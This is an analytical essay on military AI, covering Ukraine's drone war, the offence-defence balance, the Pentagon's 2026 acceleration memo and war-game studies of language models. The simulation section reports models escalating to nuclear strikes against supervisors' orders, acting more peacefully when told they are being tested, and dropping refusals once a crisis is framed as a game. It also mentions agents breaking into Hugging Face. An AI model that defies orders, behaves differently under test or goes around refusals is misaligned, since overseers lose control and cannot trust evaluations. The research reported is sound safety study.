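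Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. As its title suggests, the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) offered only assurances and did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. Russia could also veto any response by the UN Security Council. The Rio Treaty worked better for Costa Rica partly because it obliged stronger states to help and the strongest of them wanted to.

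Keeping its nuclear weapons might not have made Ukraine safe. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to take over the warheads and maintain them, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Russia might have attacked to stop it. A working Ukrainian deterrent might well have prevented the 2022 invasion, but nobody knows whether Ukraine could have established one.

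Ukraine's experience shows most clearly that preparation matters. In March 2014 the acting defence minister said that only about 6,000 of the country's ground troops were ready for combat, and Russia took Crimea almost without fighting. By 2022 the army had been through eight years of reform, foreign training and fighting in the east, and it stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. Its strength did not deter the attack, apparently because Russian leaders expected to win within days. An army that an enemy underestimates can still prevent conquest, though in this case hundreds of thousands of people were killed or wounded.

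Ukrainians also tried unarmed resistance. After Russian troops occupied Kherson in March 2022, thousands of people protested in the streets. Soldiers fired on the crowds and abducted organisers, and the protests faded within weeks. The Russians left that November because the Ukrainian army had cut their supply routes. The protests were improvised, whereas Sharp proposed trained resistance, but his plan would have to work under the same sort of occupation.

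Since then the war has shown how AI can help both attackers and defenders. Operators lose many drones when jamming cuts the radio link, so engineers have added software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If so, one or two drones could achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Her figures are estimates, since nobody can run a controlled trial on a battlefield.

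Ukraine has also begun using small interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, against Russian attack drones that cost tens of thousands. The difference in cost matters in a long war. Suppose Russia launches 500 drones at $35,000 each, or $17.5 million in all. Firing one Patriot missile, at about $4 million, at each drone would cost $2 billion, while sending two $3,000 interceptors after each would cost $3 million. These interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs expensive missiles like the Patriot.

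### Attack, defence and numbers

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, explains why war is more likely when attack has the advantage. Aggressive states expect to win, every state would rather strike first than wait, and peaceful states have more reason to fear their neighbours' armies and may attack because of it. The security dilemma gets worse for the same reasons.

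In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attacker and defender both invest more, the extra investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes for cybersecurity. In a ground war, for example, an attacker can find an undefended stretch of border if each side has only a few soldiers, but if each has a million, the defender can cover the whole line.

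A similar pattern can arise with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. It can expect nine usable flaws if that probability is 10 per cent, 25 if it is 50 per cent, nine again at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent. Better AI for finding flaws could therefore make software less safe before making it safer. One usable flaw may be all the attacker needs, and even at 99 per cent it has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one.

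This good outcome assumes that defenders use the tools and then fix what they find. Hospitals and small firms with old software may do neither, in which case more investment by attackers only helps attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the value of asking which side AI favours, since the aim should be to push the balance towards defence either way. That is good advice for people who choose which tools to build, but a government deciding how much to fear its neighbours still has to estimate which side AI favours.

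*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that missiles probably favour the attacker as their numbers grow. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of missiles, ten get through in an attack with 100, and 100 get through if both sides have ten times as many, while the number of cities to defend stays the same. The defender's position may be even worse in biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that tools built for defence can shift the balance unpredictably.

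AI can shift the balance toward either attack or defence. On the front line in Ukraine, swarms of small drones make it very dangerous for either army to move in the open, which mostly helps the side holding its position. Drones also help the attacker, who can send hundreds of long-range ones at power stations.

### Forces that can only defend

A country that could defend itself but not attack others might escape the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that this requires defence to be easier than attack, and other states to be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When both conditions hold, peaceful countries can protect themselves without frightening each other. During the 1980s, some West European researchers proposed armies of this kind, with many anti-tank weapons and few tanks.

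Short-range interceptors come fairly close to making a country's defensive intentions obvious, though Dobos doubts that any country can fully do so. A neighbour can see that a drone with a range of 20 kilometres can't reach its capital, and a software update can't give the drone more fuel. AI for cyberdefence offers neighbours little such reassurance, because a program that finds flaws in its owner's networks can find them in anyone's. A country that wants to reassure its neighbours would therefore do better to buy weapons with visible physical limits.

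Even purely defensive weapons can frighten a rival that relies on retaliation to deter attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. An AI system that made a nuclear power's defences nearly perfect would alarm its rivals for the same reason, even if that country wanted only protection. This is much less of a problem for most countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

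A purely defensive army also gives its enemy time and safety to prepare the next attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them against bombers at airfields far from the front. The bombers had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, so destroying them on the ground was one of the cheapest ways to protect people. But Russia also keeps such bombers to deliver nuclear weapons, so it could see a defensive operation by a country fighting for survival as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

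## Whether military use of AI reduces danger or adds to it

The danger a new weapon brings depends partly on how carefully its owner introduces it. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its approach to AI in a memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and told commanders to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

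Hegseth did not define alignment. If he used the word as AI researchers do, he was prepared to field systems that sometimes don't do what people intend. But he may have meant only that offices should act before they all agree. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, takes him to mean that moving imperfectly is better than moving too slowly, which fits either meaning.

### What Hegseth ordered

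Hegseth's memo says the Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". One of Hegseth's seven priority projects will develop AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. Another aims to turn intelligence into new weapons within hours.

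The memo's "any lawful use" clause soon led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, but the memo's other effects are harder to judge. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it was the Pentagon's third strategy for speeding up AI in four years, and The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not follow the announcement. The memo's order to remove barriers also doesn't show how many tests officials have skipped.

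Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the plan measures success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not by how reliable it is. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as usage. But he ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment and none on errors.

### The case for adoption

Supporters of rapid adoption usually start with China. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that it aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the best openly available Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. A lead that short means little in war, because armed forces take years to learn to use a new system. A country that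 waited until it trusted AI completely might fall far behind an enemy with years of practice.

This is a good reason to start early, but a much weaker one for the 30-day rule. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system people trust in operations. Closing that gap requires clean data, secure equipment, clear authority and human accountability. A newer model doesn't provide any of these, and skipping tests probably makes trust harder to earn. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut.

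Military adoption of AI might save lives directly. Software can combine radar, satellite and radio signals faster than a human staff can, which gives commanders more time to decide whether a warning is real. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting software to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. With smaller staffs, fewer people would have to work in command posts within range of enemy missiles. Machines could also take over jobs such as carrying supplies to the front, though Dobos would add that leaders may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

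AI might also help soldiers tell civilians from combatants. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. On that account, trusting the system would have prevented the deaths.

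### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the evidence against rapid adoption comes from simulations in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, lead imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, act as leaders who could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of twelve newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not remove the danger.

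*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) staged 21 two-player games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model playing the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. On every turn, each model announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline, and the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

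The models used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games and threatened a full strategic attack in 16. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the violence. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but with a deadline it became far more aggressive and won three-quarters. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

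Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. The game rewarded winning, and some players received a warning that their opportunity might not come again, which encouraged them to escalate. In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step that a simulated accident then escalated. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. But Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

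Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions far more often. They wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent.

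Payne's 95 per cent is higher than this 2 per cent partly because it is a share of games rather than of answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two models made about 31 decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure of the games and differences between the models.

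Jensen and colleagues' most worrying result is that the models often answered the same question differently when asked again. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

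The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of crisis answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias, because some countries threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

The language and framing of a prompt also affect how models respond to questions about nuclear use. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an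 academic game. Refusals therefore offer little protection, since anyone can describe a real crisis as a game.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war to change another government's policy. The average across 12,800 judgements was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and the score fell for every model. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models before he added the sentence, and civilian deaths were the most important for 12 afterwards.

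Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model behaves more peacefully when it recognises a test, an army's tests could make the model look safer than it will be in use. Testers would have to disguise their tests, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising them.

Simulations can't show how often AI advice would lead to a real war. Researchers usually question a general-purpose model on its own, whereas a military system would have special instructions, secret documents and tools, and officers who could argue with it. Jensen and colleagues think each such system needs separate testing. Companies also replace their models every few months, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. The experiments are better evidence about reliability, because a deadline, a change of language or a single added sentence changed what some models recommended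 about war. An army needs to find such weaknesses before it depends on a system.

### Why people accept a machine's advice

When AI only advises, safety depends on whether people notice bad advice. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An automated system had made the initial error, and the crews' established practice was to rely on its automatic settings.

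Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Hegseth's plan to give AI to three million military and civilian staff could create many more people who know only a little about AI and so may rely on it too much.

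Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to over-trust AI. The researchers suggest that military education and teaching about AI helped, but they can't prove it. The result is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a voluntary survey that took about twelve minutes. An exhausted officer under fire might behave more like the crews of the Vincennes or the Patriot batteries.

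Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications and gets 100 wrong. If wary operators catch half of the errors, 50 remain. A better system might get only ten wrong, but if its operators have come to trust it and catch only one, nine remain.

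The second system is much safer, so over-trust is not a reason to prefer a bad machine. But its operators prevent only one error in 1,000 cases, so their approval adds very little. If an enemy learns to fool the system and its accuracy drops to 90 per cent, operators who still catch only one error in ten will miss 90 errors in every 1,000 cases. To catch more, they would have to notice quickly that the system had become worse, and people learn a system's weaknesses by working with it. Replacing the model every few months takes away some of that knowledge.

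### Gaza and Iran

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed example. Kahn and colleagues describe two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that the Israeli military has used to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Israel's use of such software is well established, but people disagree about how much its officers relied on it.

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, in an investigation published in April 2024, that the army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that a machine identified militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.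 Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They believe the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

If the officers' anonymous testimony is accurate, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Kahn and colleagues' explanation puts responsibility on the commanders rather than the machine. That seems right but incomplete, because software lets a commander with a low standard of proof apply it to far more people. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many people died who would have lived without a computer's recommendation.

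The second example is the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively, and that commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time, but say that commanders still made the decisions. This is evidence that AI makes targeting faster. Investigators would need to compare mistaken strikes in this war with those in earlier wars to find out whether it also makes targeting more accurate.

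Faster targeting also leaves people less time to check each target. If twenty people each work twelve hours a day and together handle 1,000 targets, they can spend about 14 minutes of work on each one, while a staff of 2,000 could spend 24 hours. Software can do much of that work. But if someone needs an hour to confirm that no family has moved into a building, the commander has to attack fewer targets, hire more people or skip the check. People who hope that AI will spare civilians assume that armies will use some of the time it saves for such checks, and the Pentagon's emphasis on speed makes that less likely.

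### Who decides how safe a weapon must be

Some critics blame people who say they care about AI safety for lowering the standards that weapons have to meet. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They start with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in ordinary life. He thought engineers should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it.

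Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have taken over the job of judging whether AI is safe, and have changed what "safety" means. To an engineer, a system is safe if its risk of causing harm is acceptably low in a particular use. AI developers often use the word to mean that a model follows its makers' intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. A regulator certifies a particular design of aircraft for particular conditions, whereas AI developers test a general-purpose model on puzzles and general tasks and then offer it to the military. Khlaaf and West say the supposed race with China is used to excuse this weaker evidence.

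An engineer would want demanding tests. For safety-critical equipment, the strictest of four common standards allows a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 uses. To be 95 per cent sure that a system meets it, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. To finish within the Pentagon's 30 days, they would have to run 1,000 a day. Computers can easily run that many simulated trials, but field trials against an opponent who is trying to fool the system are much slower.

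Khlaaf and West are right that a general test can't show that a model is fit to choose targets, but they are less convincing about who is to blame. Hegseth told commanders not to wait for alignment, so he was not using it to make military AI sound safe. Anthropic refused to let its models run autonomous weapons because the models were not reliable enough, which is the kind of reason Starr would have recognised. Khlaaf and West's claim that the risk of AI acting on its own is speculative was also easier to argue in 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

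Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that diplomats don't have the tools to apply it to AI, so AI researchers must help lead the work. Their model is the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957. They also suggest studying whether limits on computing power could apply only to military AI. A government could evade such limits by using a civilian data centre for military work, so inspectors would need access to both civilian and military sites.

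They also suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control over their weapons. An enemy officer can hesitate, as Petrov did in 1983, and that hesitation benefits both sides.

Fujimoto and Benz accept that arms control may reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and that governments are unwilling to be open about military AI. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. They think such setbacks make the work more urgent. But urgency does not make governments more willing, and AI researchers can't make them sign agreements. Khlaaf and West's warning also still applies, since many of the best-qualified researchers work for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Researchers could reasonably develop the tests while legislatures and treaty negotiators decide what level of risk to accept.

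### A compromise and how far policy meets it

Someone who fears AI could accept a compromise between banning it from armies and adopting it at full speed. Armies would adopt AI only after proper testing, people would decide on each use of force, and AI would have no part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A pacifist could support these limits without approving of the armies they apply to.

American policy on testing has become more cautious since January. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points to a 2 June executive order on AI security and a 6 June presidential memorandum on national security, though both still aim at faster adoption. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes proof of a system's quality a contract requirement. AI must be reliable enough for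 its task, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable and controllable.

These sensible requirements partly answer the criticism of Hegseth's strategy. But the government now does the testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Officials under pressure to deploy quickly may judge systems leniently. Nuclear weapons were fitted with locks because outsiders could overrule the armed forces. A requirement that AI be "reliable enough" will protect people only if someone sets a maximum failure rate for each use and can stop a system that exceeds it.

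The second part, human decisions on force, has weaker support. The Pentagon's rule requires appropriate human judgement, but Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration, not a treaty, that urges states to train people against automation bias. American and Russian delegates have since removed a requirement for human checks from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. Even a firm rule would achieve little if the person deciding had only seconds or saw only what the software selected. The rule would need to guarantee enough time, independent evidence and the freedom to refuse, with narrow exceptions such as defence against incoming missiles.

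Policy comes closest to the compromise in the case of nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify these promises, and a government might see an advantage in breaking one. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people then have less chance to back down.

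The promises also cover only the decision, not the advice that leads to it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services, with AI sorting the information as it arrives. The plan includes links to the communications that control nuclear weapons. A president could make the final decision personally, as promised, after software had chosen which reports to show and which options to offer.

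Even a very good warning system would need someone to question its alarms. Suppose it never misses an attack and raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. About 99 of every 100 alarms would then be false. An officer who doubted an alarm would nearly always be right, but might have only a few minutes to persuade anyone else.
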